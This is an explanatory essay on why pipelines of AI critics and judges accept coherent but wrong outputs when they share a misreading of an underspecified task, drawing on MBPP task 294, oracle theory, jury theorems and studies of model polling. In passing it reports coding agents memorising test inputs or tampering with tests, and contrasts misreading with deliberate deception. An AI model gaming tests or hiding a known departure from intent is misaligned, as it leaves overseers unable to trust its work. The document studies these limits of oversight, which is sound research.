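# Coherent but wrong outputs that model critics and judges accept, and why exposing them takes an outside reference

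## What a shared misreading is and how it passes every check

Large language models take an instruction in ordinary language and return text or a program, but the instruction usually leaves something open. Someone who asks for the "non-repeated" elements of a list may want each distinct element once, or only the elements that occur once. For the list 1, 1, 2, the first reading gives 1 and 2, and the second gives only 2. *MHPP* (2024), a study of code-writing models, traces some of GPT-4's mistakes on an older set of programming tasks to ambiguous wording, including this phrase.

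An instruction is underspecified when outputs that behave differently would all satisfy it, but its author intended only some of them. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) sorts the causes into ambiguity, incompleteness and contradiction, and rewrites benchmark tasks to produce each. For a task that asks for the length of a string, the ambiguous version asks how much content is in a given piece, which could mean characters or words. The contradictory version still asks for the length, but declares that the function returns a string.

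A model that receives such an instruction has to choose an interpretation. It may choose one the author didn't intend and carry it out without error, which produces a coherent-but-wrong output. If the models that check the work interpret the instruction the same way, they share the misreading and find nothing to object to.

### The pipeline

Developers often chain several models, or several copies of one model, so that some check the others. Usually, an implementer produces an output and checks it, a critic searches it for faults, and a judge accepts or rejects it. Systems vary considerably in what they show each model.

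In *AgentForge* (2026), a framework for automated software engineering, a coder works from a description of one step, and a tester then writes tests from the code and the same description. If the tests fail, a debugger repairs the code using the error output. Finally, a critic reads the original task and every step with its code and results, and returns PASS or FAIL. In *ExecuGraph* (2026), a reviewer reads the code but can only advise, because in an early version a confidently wrong reviewer had suppressed correct programs. An evaluator that reads both the code and the problem decides whether to accept the program. For problems outside a curated set, a model writes the evaluator's tests, including the expected values.

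Other designs give the checkers more context. The critics in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) receive the full history of the model they check: its instruction, tool calls and tool results. *Adversarial Review* (2026), a code review workflow, starts each reviewer and critic with no memory of earlier ones and with the full context in its prompt.

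Judges are mostly asked about correctness. An evaluator in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) sees a question and a model's answer, and replies only yes or no on whether the answer and its reasoning are correct. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) instead instructs its judge not to check numerical outputs, because working them out mentally is unreliable, and to look for structural faults such as unfinished branches. *FlowCompile* (2026) does ask its judge whether a model understood its task, but the judge can answer only by comparing that model's understanding with its own. Some judges, as in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), work from a list of requirements and mark each one "success" or "fail".

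A list of requirements or ExecuGraph's curated tests can carry extra information about what the author wanted. Otherwise, these checkers have only the instruction itself or another model's earlier work on it.

### One task, followed through

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a benchmark of 974 short programming tasks. Crowdworkers wrote a description, a reference solution and three tests for each task, and were told to make the description concrete enough that a person could write the code without asking for clarification. The researchers then inspected and edited a subset by hand until they judged every description in it unambiguous to a human.

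Task 294 is in the hand-checked file, *sanitized mbpp*. Its whole description is "Write a function to find the maximum value in a given heterogeneous list." A heterogeneous list mixes types, such as text and numbers. The reference solution returns the largest integer in the list.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave the task to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, several times. Each time, the model wrote a program that returned the largest number of any kind, including decimals, whereas the developer's tests required the largest integer. The three original tests cannot reveal the difference, because their lists hold only words and whole numbers, so both programs pass. The difference shows only under MBPP+, the much larger test suite that Richter and Papadakis used. The crowdworker may not have cared about decimals, and may have filtered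 for integers only to skip the words. The example works only if, as Richter and Papadakis assume, the benchmark's behaviour is what the crowdworker intended.

For the made-up list `['Python', 3, 7.5, 4, 'version']`, the intended program returns 4, while the program based on the other reading returns 7.5. The following example of how a competent pipeline could handle the second program is also made up.

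The implementer checks its own work first. It rereads the task and traces the code through the list. The code drops the words, finds that 7.5 is larger than 3 and 4, and returns 7.5. The implementer then writes a test with the same list. It bases the expected value on its own reading of the task, which gives 7.5, so the test passes.

The critic starts fresh with the task, the code and the test results. It checks whether a word in the list could crash the comparison and finds that it could not. It then checks a list with no numbers and finds a real fault, since taking the maximum of an empty sequence raises an error in Python. The implementer adds a line to handle that case. This criticism is useful, but it doesn't change how the task is read. To object to 7.5, the critic would have to interpret "value" as "integer", and the description gives it little reason to, because 7.5 is a value in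 the list and is greater than 4.

When the judge receives the work, the tests already pass and the critic's one complaint has been answered. The judge compares the function with the description, finds that it returns the maximum value in a mixed list, and accepts it.

All three could have done their jobs well. The same checks would also flag a correct program. If the implementer's function had returned 4, a critic that took the task to be finding the largest number would have reported a bug, because the function had skipped 7.5.

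A judge can accept a misreading even when it has the correct answer. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a study of how models handle ambiguous questions, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare answers with a reference. The researchers checked 30 of its verdicts by hand and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the annotated intention was to learn who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The model answered that the two characters are unnamed, which the researchers considered a correct answer to a different and more obvious reading. The judge disregarded the reference and accepted the answer. A single error in 30 verdicts is too little evidence to estimate how often this happens.

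### The definition

Richter and Papadakis put the matter formally. Let *d* be the description of a task, and let *I(d)* be the set of programs that count as feasible interpretations of it:

*I(d)* = {*P*₁, *P*₂, …}

The intended program, *P\**, is one member of this set. For task 294, the set contains the largest-integer program, the largest-number program, and arguably one that returns the alphabetically last word.

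We can sample a model repeatedly on *d* and group together the programs that give the same output on every input in a test set *T*. If the samples form more than one group, the model has produced more than one interpretation. If they form only one group although *I(d)* has several members, the model has collapsed onto one interpretation. The collapse is benign when that interpretation is *P\** and detrimental when it is some other program *P′*.

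Claude's programs for task 294 collapsed detrimentally, but that verdict depends on *T*. If *T* contains only the three original tests, the largest-number program and the largest-integer program fall in the same group, and the collapse looks benign. Adding the list that contains 7.5 puts them in different groups. The samples alone can't show which kind of collapse has occurred, because all ten programs can be identical whether or not they do what the author wanted.

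A shared misreading differs from this definition in two ways. The definition concerns one model sampled many times, whereas a shared misreading also requires the critic and the judge to check against *P′*. The definition also doesn't require *P′* to be a member of *I(d)*, so a model that makes the same blunder in every sample collapses detrimentally too. In their experiments, Richter and Papadakis count every task on which all samples behave alike and none passes the benchmark's tests, so their figure of over 10% of MBPP tasks includes repeated blunders as well as misreadings. For a misreading in the strict sense, *P′* must be a program that the instruction allows. The output is then wrong because it departs from what the instruction's author intended, and it may contain no logical fault.

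*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes the same trap in testing. A coding agent interprets a written specification, then derives both the program and the tests from that interpretation. If the interpretation is wrong, the program and tests match each other but not the specification. Sion and April call this a common-mode failure, an engineering term for supposedly separate parts that fail together from one cause. Task 294 is a harder case because the written description permits the largest-number program. The mismatch is between the description and what its author wanted. Sion and April call this the requirement gap, and they argue that no amount of verification against the specification can close it.

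### Failures that look similar

Several other faults also end with a wrong output and a satisfied checker, but they have different causes and yield to different remedies.

An execution error is a mistake in carrying out a reading. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports one in its own grading software. A judge model labelled answers CORRECT or INCORRECT, and a short program then searched each verdict for the word CORRECT. Since INCORRECT contains CORRECT, the program counted every wrong answer as right, and a very small model appeared to have perfect accuracy on a trivia test. The researchers understood what the program was for but wrote code that didn't do it, and the impossible score revealed the mistake. The largest-number program does what its implementer meant, so its output shows no such sign of error.

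Tests can also be merely incomplete. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) uses an MBPP task on Armstrong numbers, which equal the sum of their digits after each digit is raised to the power of the number of digits. Code with sloppy arithmetic often gets small integers right and then fails on hidden inputs of twenty digits. The definition of an Armstrong number is not in dispute, so the tests only need more inputs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) generated many additional test inputs for another benchmark, HumanEval, and exposed a significant amount of wrong code that had passed the original tests. Task 294 combines incomplete tests with a misreading, which went undetected because the original tests left out decimals. Extra inputs would have exposed it only if the expected outputs came from someone who wanted integers.

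Gaming the visible tests requires an incentive. An agent that works until its tests pass can satisfy them without doing the task, and Sion and April cite experiments in which coding agents memorised test inputs or tampered with the tests. On task 294, a gaming program might store the answers 5, 25 and 50 for the three published lists, which a critic who read the code would see at once. A misreading can happen without any incentive, and it produces ordinary, sensible code.

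Deliberate deception requires even more, because the implementer would have to know that the author wanted integers, return something else and hide the fact. The critics in the atomistic simulation framework use separate votes for errors and ill intent. One "Reject" vote, for a definite error, sends the work back for revision, while one "Malicious" vote makes it fail outright. A shared misreading instead fits the framework's description of a "Pass", which means that the work followed the instruction and the critic detected no errors. An honest implementer also ought to state its reading if asked, which should make a misreading easier to uncover than a lie.

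The last of these related cases is the critic that gives in to pressure. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction"* is mainly about models that retract their answers when a user pushes back, and a critic can drop a sound objection for the same reason. Adversarial Review guards against this and against haste. Its instructions tell an agent to stop if it thinks, for example, that the user is in a hurry or that the critic will agree anyway. Such rules can keep a critic from dropping an objection it already has. On task 294 the critic never had one, and a fresh critic under no pressure would still start from the same thirteen words.

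### Oracles and independent references

The pipeline lacks what software testers call a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether a program's output is right for a given input. William Howden wrote in 1981 that testing requires "an external mechanism" for checking output (quoted on the software-testing site DevelopSense). His examples include tables, values worked out by hand and informal descriptions of the design.

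In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle as a function that takes a record of what a tester did and how the program responded, and returns true or false. The function may be partial, giving no verdict on some cases. They measure real oracles against an imaginary one, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer but is unavailable outside trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. For the illustrative list, a judge that reads the task as asking for the largest number is neither sound nor complete, since it accepts the wrong answer, 7.5, and would reject the right one, 4. When automated oracles fall short, Barr and colleagues write, the final source of information is a human who knows the unwritten expectations.

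So a pipeline can have an oracle that isn't independent. In ExecuGraph, the expected values that a model writes are an oracle, but they come from a model's reading of the problem, which may be the same reading that is being checked. An independent reference is information about the intended result that doesn't derive from that reading, such as a held-out test, a document or information from the author.

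The outside reference can be very small. *Accurate Programming* (2011), a tutorial, collects a few examples from the customer before writing a function that returns the larger of two numbers. One example is that the maximum of 1 and −3 is 1, which rules out the possibility that the customer wanted the number of greatest magnitude, −3. For task 294, the equivalent is one test with a decimal in the input and an expected answer of 4, from someone who knows that only integers count.

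## The view that agreement between models cannot verify an answer

One view of model checking is that approval from any number of models cannot replace information from someone who knows what the instruction's author wanted. Models can agree because they share a misreading or because they understood the task, so their agreement doesn't show whether they understood it.

### When a passed check is evidence

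A passed check supports an output only if right outputs pass more often than wrong ones. The likelihood ratio measures how much support it gives:

LR = P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong)

We multiply the odds that an output is right before the check by this ratio to get the odds after it passes. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If a checker shares the implementer's reading of the instruction, a well-executed misreading looks the same to it as a correct output, because both do what the checker thinks was requested. Both then pass equally often, so the ratio for those two possibilities is 1.

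This holds over a run of tasks, but a single task can look worse. On task 294, the misreading judge passes 7.5 and fails 4, so its approval is evidence that an output is wrong. But the same models read many other tasks as intended, and on those the judge passes correct outputs as readily as it passed the 7.5 program. Over the whole run, it passes correct and incorrect outputs at the same rate.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of an implementer's outputs are correct, 20% contain an execution error and 10% carry out a shared misreading. Three model checkers examine each output. Each passes correct and misread outputs with probability 0.95 and execution errors with probability 0.3, and their mistakes are otherwise independent. A fourth check then compares the outputs that pass all three with a reference. It passes 95% of correct outputs but only 10% of either kind of wrong output.

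| Outputs that remain | Correct | Execution error | Shared misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| After one model check | 81.1% | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| After two | 85.4% | 2.4% | 12.2% |
| After three | 86.8% | 0.8% | 12.4% |
| After the reference check | 98.4% | 0.1% | 1.5% |

The model checkers are worth having because they cut the total error from 30% to about 13%. But the ratio of correct to misread outputs is 7 to 1 before the first check and still 7 to 1 after the third. The misread share rises slightly because the checks remove execution errors. With more model checks, the correct share would approach but never exceed 87.5%. The reference check has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 against misreadings, which raises the 7 to 1 ratio to 66.5 to 1. The reference check alone would leave a total error of about 4%.

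Someone who treats each approval as independent evidence will be badly overconfident. In this example, the first checker passes about 52% of all wrong outputs, so its overall likelihood ratio is 1.84. Multiplying the odds by 1.84 three times suggests that 93.6% of the outputs with three approvals are correct, when the true figure is 86.8%. After ten approvals, the same method gives 99.9%, but the true figure is only 87.5%.

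These results assume that misread and correct outputs pass equally often, which is false to the extent that the checkers read the tasks differently. Suppose that each checker shares the misreading on only half of the affected tasks, and on the other half treats the misread output as it would an execution error. If the three checkers' halves are independent, misreadings fall to 3.9% of the outputs that pass all three, and adding more checkers would push that share towards zero. If all three misread the same half, the share is 6.8%, and adding similar checkers cannot bring it below 6.7%. Each checker catches the same number of misreadings in both cases, so testing checkers one at a time would not reveal which case holds.

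The dispute is therefore empirical. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) takes the opposite view. It has models from different families solve each problem separately and offers a formula for predicting how accurate their consensus will be.

### A jury with one body of evidence

The usual case for polling rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each juror is more likely than not to be right, and the jurors' votes are independent given the facts, then the probability of a correct majority approaches certainty as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that the independence condition rarely holds. Jurors all see the same evidence, not the crime itself, and that evidence can mislead, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene. So even an observer who knows that the defendant is guilty should expect the eleventh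 juror to acquit after seeing the first ten do so.

Dietrich and List therefore assume that votes are independent given the evidence, rather than given the facts, and that each juror has a better than even chance of interpreting the evidence as an ideal observer would. The probability of a correct majority then converges to the probability that the evidence isn't misleading as the jury grows. In an invented example, the evidence points the right way in 90% of cases and each juror interprets it ideally 80% of the time. One juror is right 74% of the time and a majority of three about 82%, but no jury can exceed 90%, because voting can correct jurors' errors of interpretation but not misleading evidence.

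In a pipeline, the instruction corresponds to the jurors' shared evidence. An ideal reader of task 294 would arguably return the largest number, and a larger panel of good readers would only reach that answer more reliably. The analogy is imperfect because Dietrich and List count everything the jurors are exposed to as shared evidence, while models also draw on what they learned in training about what people usually mean by such instructions, which may differ from one model to another. Earlier jury models allowed for opinion leaders or schools of thought among the jurors, and there a larger jury usually still approached certainty, only more slowly. Whether a growing panel of models slowly approaches certainty or levels off below it depends on which kind of dependence its members have.

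Majority voting can also fail when the checkers are independent. *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth* (Lahno, 2014) shows that a majority of equally competent experts who judge independently from the same evidence need not be authoritative, because an expert's "yes" and "no" can differ in weight. For example, the invented checkers above are 14 times as likely to reject an execution error as a correct output, but only about 3 times as likely to approve a correct output as an execution error. Two approvals and one rejection therefore favour an execution error by about 1.4 to 1, before we consider how common such errors are. A pipeline should take a lone objection seriously, but there will be no objection when all the checkers share a misreading.

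Dependence alone doesn't make a second opinion worthless. In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects the general principle that opinions which depend on one another count for no more than one. The likelihood-ratio argument relies only on the narrower condition that correct and misread outputs pass equally often.

### Polling five models

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether polling makes answers more truthful when there is no proof checker or test suite to filter them. They used four sets of questions with two possible answers:

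- 100 factual questions from BoolQ
- 100 short scenarios from Com2Sense, for which the model says whether the scenario makes sense
- 35 yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level problems
- 100 forecasting questions, which they call Predict-the-Future, about events after the models' training data ended

The five models were Gemma-3-4B, GPT-oss-20B, GPT-oss-120B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. They came from three families and ranged from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. All are open models that lag well behind the best current ones. Some prompts asked only for an answer, some also asked for a confidence from 0 to 100, and others asked what percentage of language models would answer yes. For each question and each type of prompt, the researchers drew 25 samples per model at each of two temperatures, 0.7 and 1.0, where temperature controls how random the sampling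 is. They counted 375,000 responses in total.

The researchers used five rules to combine the responses, applying each to 25 samples from a single model and to 125 votes pooled from all five models. Majority vote picks the most frequent answer, and highest confidence picks the answer stated with the most confidence. Two other rules weight each vote, one by the model's confidence and the other by the model's prediction of how popular the answer will be. The fifth, "surprisingly popular", picks the answer that gets more votes than the models predicted.

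No rule consistently beat a single answer. The table gives the range of accuracy across models at temperature 1.0, where each crowd consists of samples from one model. The Com2Sense range excludes Gemma.

| Questions | Single answers | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 10–28% | 9–29% | 8–29% |
| BoolQ | 61–80% | 61–80% | 60–82% |
| Predict-the-Future | 49–53% | 45–54% | 48–52% |
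| Com2Sense | 52–76% | 28–77% | 33–75% |

A rule that helped in one case often hurt in another. For example, weighting votes by predicted popularity raised Gemma's score on BoolQ from 61% to 70% but lowered GPT-oss-20B's from 74% to 67%.

On HLE, the models did far worse than coin-flipping, which suggests that they lean towards the same wrong answers. But the exam's makers had discarded questions that leading models of the time answered correctly, so a yes/no question stayed in largely because models tended to get it wrong. Although the result shows that voting can't correct a shared error, it doesn't show how common such errors are on ordinary questions.

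Denisov-Blanch and colleagues consider the forecasting questions their clearest negative test, because polling should have worked there if the models had hidden expertise to pool. But each model's single answers were right about half the time, as guesses would be. If the models had no useful information about these events, polling would fail even if their errors were fully independent.

The Com2Sense figures are hard to interpret. GPT-oss-120B's single answers were right 65% of the time, but its majority votes were right on only 41% of the questions. Even if every correct majority was unanimous, about 40% of the votes on the remaining questions must have been correct on average. With votes that close, the most common answer should often change from one batch of samples to the next, yet on Com2Sense it differed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases. The scoring may account for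 this, and it seems safer not to rely on the drop from 65% to 41%.

That leaves BoolQ, where the models know a fair amount and nobody chose the questions to defeat them. Majority voting added about 6 points for GPT-oss-20B and 2 for Qwen3-32B, and changed the other three models' scores by 0.1 points or less. With 100 questions, the margin of error on each score is 7 to 10 points either way, so voting could still produce modest gains, but a large gain from 25 times the computation is unlikely.

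#### Evidence that the errors coincide

The researchers attribute these results to correlated errors. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, which makes a model's output more random, changed the most common answer for only 2.9% of the 1,575 question-model pairs.

With only two possible answers, any two models that are both wrong must agree, so Denisov-Blanch and colleagues turned to mathematics problems, which have many possible wrong answers. They took 128 problems each from MATH and AIME, two sets of competition problems, and drew 200 samples per problem. When more than one model failed a MATH problem, the models gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. On problems where a model's most frequent answer was wrong, that answer made up 65–87% of the model's wrong responses on MATH and 20–63% on AIME. These percentages partly reflect the selection, since a problem counted only if the model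 gave a wrong answer more often than any other answer.

The mathematics results also include evidence against this view. A model's most frequent answer was wrong on only 4–26% of the MATH problems, so agreement was a fairly good sign of truth on that test. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues say that polling succeeds in mathematics because a verifier can filter out the wrong answers. That explains why methods that generate many candidates and test each one succeed, but not why a plain majority vote, which uses no verifier, would have been right on most MATH problems.

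In one experiment, they generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and asked each model to choose A, B, C or D after reading each one. No answer was correct, so shared knowledge couldn't produce agreement. Some pairs of models still agreed more than chance predicts, with correlations as high as 0.35. The measure, Cohen's kappa, already allows for each model's overall preference for particular letters, so these models must have been responding in similar ways to the strings themselves.

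This experiment is closer to misreading than the factual questions are. An underspecified instruction also leaves a gap, and the results suggest that different models can tend to fill it in similar ways. But the highest reported value was 0.35, far from full agreement, and picking a letter after a meaningless string is very different from interpreting a request.

Other researchers have found the same pattern. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models that labelled maths-tutoring dialogues agreed more with one another than with human raters. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimate in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that their ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

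### The surprisingly popular answer

Majority voting fails when most people share a mistake, even if a few know better. The "surprisingly popular" rule addresses this weakness. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) introduced the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes because they know Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered.

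The rule asks everyone for two things, an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It then picks whichever answer gets more support than predicted. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues give a worked example. Suppose that 80% of people vote yes and expect 95% to agree with them. The other 20% vote no and expect 80% to vote yes. The average prediction for yes is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%

Only 80% voted "yes", fewer than predicted. "No" got 20% of the votes against a predicted 8%, so the rule correctly picks "no".

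Prelec and colleagues explain why this should work by comparing two possible worlds. Suppose 60% of people would say yes in the world where Philadelphia is not the capital, and 90% in the world where it is. A majority says yes in both worlds, so the majority vote doesn't show which one is real. People who know these percentages, but not which world they are in, will predict something between 60% and 90%. In the real world, 60% say yes, which is below nearly everyone's prediction and shows that the answer is no. Prelec and colleagues prove that if respondents are ideally rational, the rule always selects the best answer given the available evidence. In tests with people on 490 questions, on topics from state capitals to skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall and 48% fewer on state capitals alone.

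The rule did nothing comparable for language models. For every model and every set of questions, its accuracy was within about 6 points of the majority vote. On HLE, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tried the opposite rule, which picks the answer that is less popular than predicted, and it was right 80% of the time. That would be useful if it held generally, but on the other questions they report that the opposite rule did no better than chance. Without knowing the answers, nobody could tell which way to apply the rule. (An appendix to the paper credits the standard rule with large gains on HLE, but the paper's own results show none.)

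Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the rule failed because crowds of models rarely contain an informed minority. The rule needs some respondents who know the truth and expect the others to get it wrong. Repeated samples from one model differ by chance, and none has information that the others lack. Different models could in principle supply such a minority. For task 294, a few models would have to return the largest integer and predict that most others would return the largest number. If no model returns the largest integer, the rule has no minority answer to select.

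The share of yes votes that the models predicted correlated strongly with the actual share, but their confidence correlated only weakly with whether they were right. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues take this to show that predicting what others will say and identifying what is true are separate abilities, and that models are much better at the first. This also helps explain why the surprisingly popular rule failed, since it relies on a gap between the expected and actual votes, and accurate predictions leave little gap. However, the result may overstate the models' ability to predict one another, because in a crowd that usually agrees, a model can predict the others well by assuming that they will answer as it does.

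The researchers accept that polling could work if something broke the correlation between models, such as training them on separate data or for different objectives. They also suggest using a predicted consensus as a signal to look up evidence or ask a person. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the version accepted for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, keeps this proposal and describes agreement as a possible warning sign. But correct answers also produce agreement, so a rule that sent every unanimous answer to a person would send most of the correct ones too.

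### Brilliant's account of correlated errors

*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026) argues against self-checking using information theory, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. A generator produces an output *G*, and an evaluator gives it a score *S*, which leads to acceptance or rejection. *T* records whether the output is right. A hidden variable *Z* represents shared blind spots, the kinds of input on which both the generator and the evaluator tend to fail.

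The first theorem assumes that once we know *G* and *Z*, the score reveals nothing more about whether the output is right. It follows that

*I(T; S | G)* ≤ *I(T; Z | G)*

The left side is the information the score adds about correctness for someone who has already seen the output, and the right side is what *Z* would add. The limit holds because, under the assumption, the score and *Z* together give no more information about correctness than *Z* alone, and the score alone cannot give more than the two together. The same limit applies to any number of repeated critiques if they all satisfy the assumption.

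The theorem applies to the invented pipeline if *Z* is taken more broadly, as whether an output was carried out soundly, which is all the pipeline's model checkers can detect. Before any check, the uncertainty about whether an output is correct is 0.88 bits. Knowing for certain whether the execution was sound would remove 0.45 bits, so these checkers cannot remove more than that, however many are used. The remaining 0.43 bits are the uncertainty about whether a soundly executed output followed the intended reading.

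Brilliant adds that self-evaluation is useless if *Z* carries no information about correctness beyond what the output shows. The inference is valid, but its condition is in tension with the paper's own definition of a blind spot as a region where errors are far more common than usual. Knowing that an input lies in such a region would normally be substantial evidence about whether the output is right. The first theorem therefore sets an upper limit on what an evaluator can contribute, and that limit may be quite high.

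The second theorem is closer to the likelihood-ratio argument. If an evaluator accepts at least a share 1 − ε of wrong outputs, its acceptance provides at most log₂(1/(1 − ε)) bits of evidence that an output is right. For an evaluator that accepts 99% of wrong outputs, that limit is about 0.014 bits, while the reference check in the invented example provides about 3.2 bits against a misreading. The theorem is hard to dispute, but it assumes how often evaluators accept wrong outputs, which is what matters in practice.

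Brilliant also argues that repeated approvals raise confidence without adding evidence, because several approvals carry no more information than one. The theorem doesn't support so strong a claim. It limits the total information from all approvals to what *Z* reveals, and a single noisy check may provide much less than that, so further checks can add evidence. In the invented pipeline, the second and third checks raised the correct share from 81.1% to 86.8% by removing execution errors. Extra approvals add no evidence only when the evaluators all fail on the same answers, as they do on misreadings in that pipeline.

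The rest of the account is conjecture, and Brilliant largely presents it that way. Brilliant suggests that a model asked to evaluate something predicts what an evaluator would probably write, and that training for helpfulness biases this prediction towards approval. Brilliant also suggests that a fresh copy of the same model, which hasn't seen the reasoning behind an output, will make errors less correlated with the original's. Fresh copies often found flaws in manuscripts that the model had called ready in the original conversation, but Brilliant describes these observations as "indicative, not conclusive" and leaves controlled experiments to future work.

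The best outside support Brilliant cites is Ken Tsui's study of 14 models. On average, they failed to correct 64.5% of errors in their own outputs, though they could correct the same errors when someone else appeared to have made them. Inserting the word "Wait" into a model's reasoning reduced these failures by 89.3%. This is some evidence that context matters. It also counts against the claim that a model can never check itself, since the added word contained no information about the error. But the models were able to recognise these errors, and a checker can't recognise a misreading that it shares.

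In Brilliant's sketch of the method, a fresh copy of the model argues for and against the answer, but the original copy then decides which argument is better, so the final judgement is made in the context that produced the answer. The fresh copy also sees only the proposed solution. To judge whether that solution does what the author wanted, it would also need the instruction, which it would interpret with the same weights as the first copy. Brilliant concedes that a fresh context does nothing about errors that come from those weights.

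## The view that independently trained models can check one another

A fresh copy of a model has the same weights, so a natural remedy is to ask a model that somebody else trained. On this view, separately trained models give different wrong answers, so an answer that several of them reach independently is probably right, and most mistakes show up as a split vote. Ning Liu defends this view in detail in *LLMs as a Jury*, with experiments on seven benchmarks and a formula for how often a whole panel will be wrong together.

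### How the jury works

Each juror solves the problem once, without seeing any candidate answer or another juror's work. A critic or judge reads a finished answer and may accept its reasoning, whereas a juror can match an answer only by reaching it independently. All the jurors still start from the same instruction.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. Three jurors from other developers, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, then solved the problem once each. A candidate earned a point for every juror whose final answer matched its own, and the candidate with the most points won. How often an answer appeared among the 12 candidates mattered only for breaking ties.

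Liu compared this with other ways of choosing from the same 12 candidates. Self-consistency picks the most common answer. Self-scoring has one model rate each candidate from 0 to 10 and picks the highest-rated one. The upper limit in the table is the percentage of problems for which at least one candidate was right. The first five benchmarks test mathematics, from school word problems (GSM8K) to olympiad questions. GPQA Diamond tests graduate science, and MMLU-Pro tests broad knowledge.

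| Benchmark | Problems | Self-consistency | Self-scoring | Jury | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7% | 95.9% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| AIME-2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME-2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
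| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

On AIME-2024, the jury chose a right answer on 17 of the 30 problems, self-consistency on 11 and self-scoring on 9. Only those 17 problems had a right candidate, so the jury missed none. But its lead over self-consistency is only six problems, for which Liu's test gives p = 0.001 and a simple sign test on six wins and no losses gives about 0.016. The 7-point lead on OlympiadBench, a much larger set, is stronger evidence. On GPQA, the lead over self-consistency was too small to distinguish from chance, although it grew to a significant 6.6 points when DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the candidates instead.

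The jury also did at least as well as four reward models, which are trained to score solutions. On MATH-500, the reward models chose correctly 92.8–95.6% of the time and the jury 96.6%, though the gap between the jury and the best reward model could be due to chance. On GPQA, which falls outside the mathematics they were trained for, the reward models chose correctly 26.8–32.3% of the time and the jury 35.9%. The jury has the large practical advantage of needing no labelled training data for this task.

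### Different training or better models

The jurors might have won because some of them are better than Qwen3-235B, rather than because they make different errors. Liu tested this by comparing panels of different models with panels of repeated samples from one model, matched for size and average accuracy. The benefit of diversity was clear only on AIME-2024, a set of 30 problems, where the mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate. On AIME-2025 and GPQA, the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points.

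On that same set, accuracy depended a lot on which models were on the panel. The four models answering directly by majority vote were right 70% of the time. Removing Claude or Kimi lowered this to 50%, while removing Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%. Liu accepts that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal, but argues that the panel is still useful because we rarely know in advance which member is strongest.

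Liu also measured how strongly errors coincide. The correlation is 1 if two models always fail on the same problems and 0 if one model's failure gives no information about the other's. It averaged 0.68 for repeated samples of one model, 0.52 for three Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 for models from different families. The difference between the last two averages is small, and it did not hold on every benchmark. On three of the five that Liu used for this comparison, including GPQA, the Qwen models' errors were slightly less correlated than those of models from different families. A different model clearly adds something that another sample from the same model does not, but the evidence that it must come from a different developer is weak.

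*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), an outside paper, supports the broader idea. It passes one model's answer through a second model of similar size from another family and finds that disagreement between the two is a reliable sign of error. The paper adds the condition that the second model's probabilities must track correctness better than the first model's do. Two models that share a misreading would not meet this condition.

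### How often a whole panel is wrong together

Liu calls the share of problems on which every model gives the same wrong answer the shared-error floor. No measure of agreement can flag these errors, because the panel is unanimous. The formula for the floor uses four numbers:

- *a*, the models' average accuracy
- *ρ*, the correlation between two models' errors
- *s*, the probability that a model which errs gives the shared wrong answer, the one that other erring models also tend to give
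- *M*, the number of models on the panel

If each of *M* models has the same probability *p* of solving a problem, and the models succeed or fail independently once *p* is fixed, then all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴹ. But problems differ in difficulty, so Liu lets *p* vary between problems according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Its parameters, *ak* and (1 − *a*)*k*, give it a mean of *a*, and *k* controls the spread. When *k* is small, most problems are either easy for every model or hard for every model.

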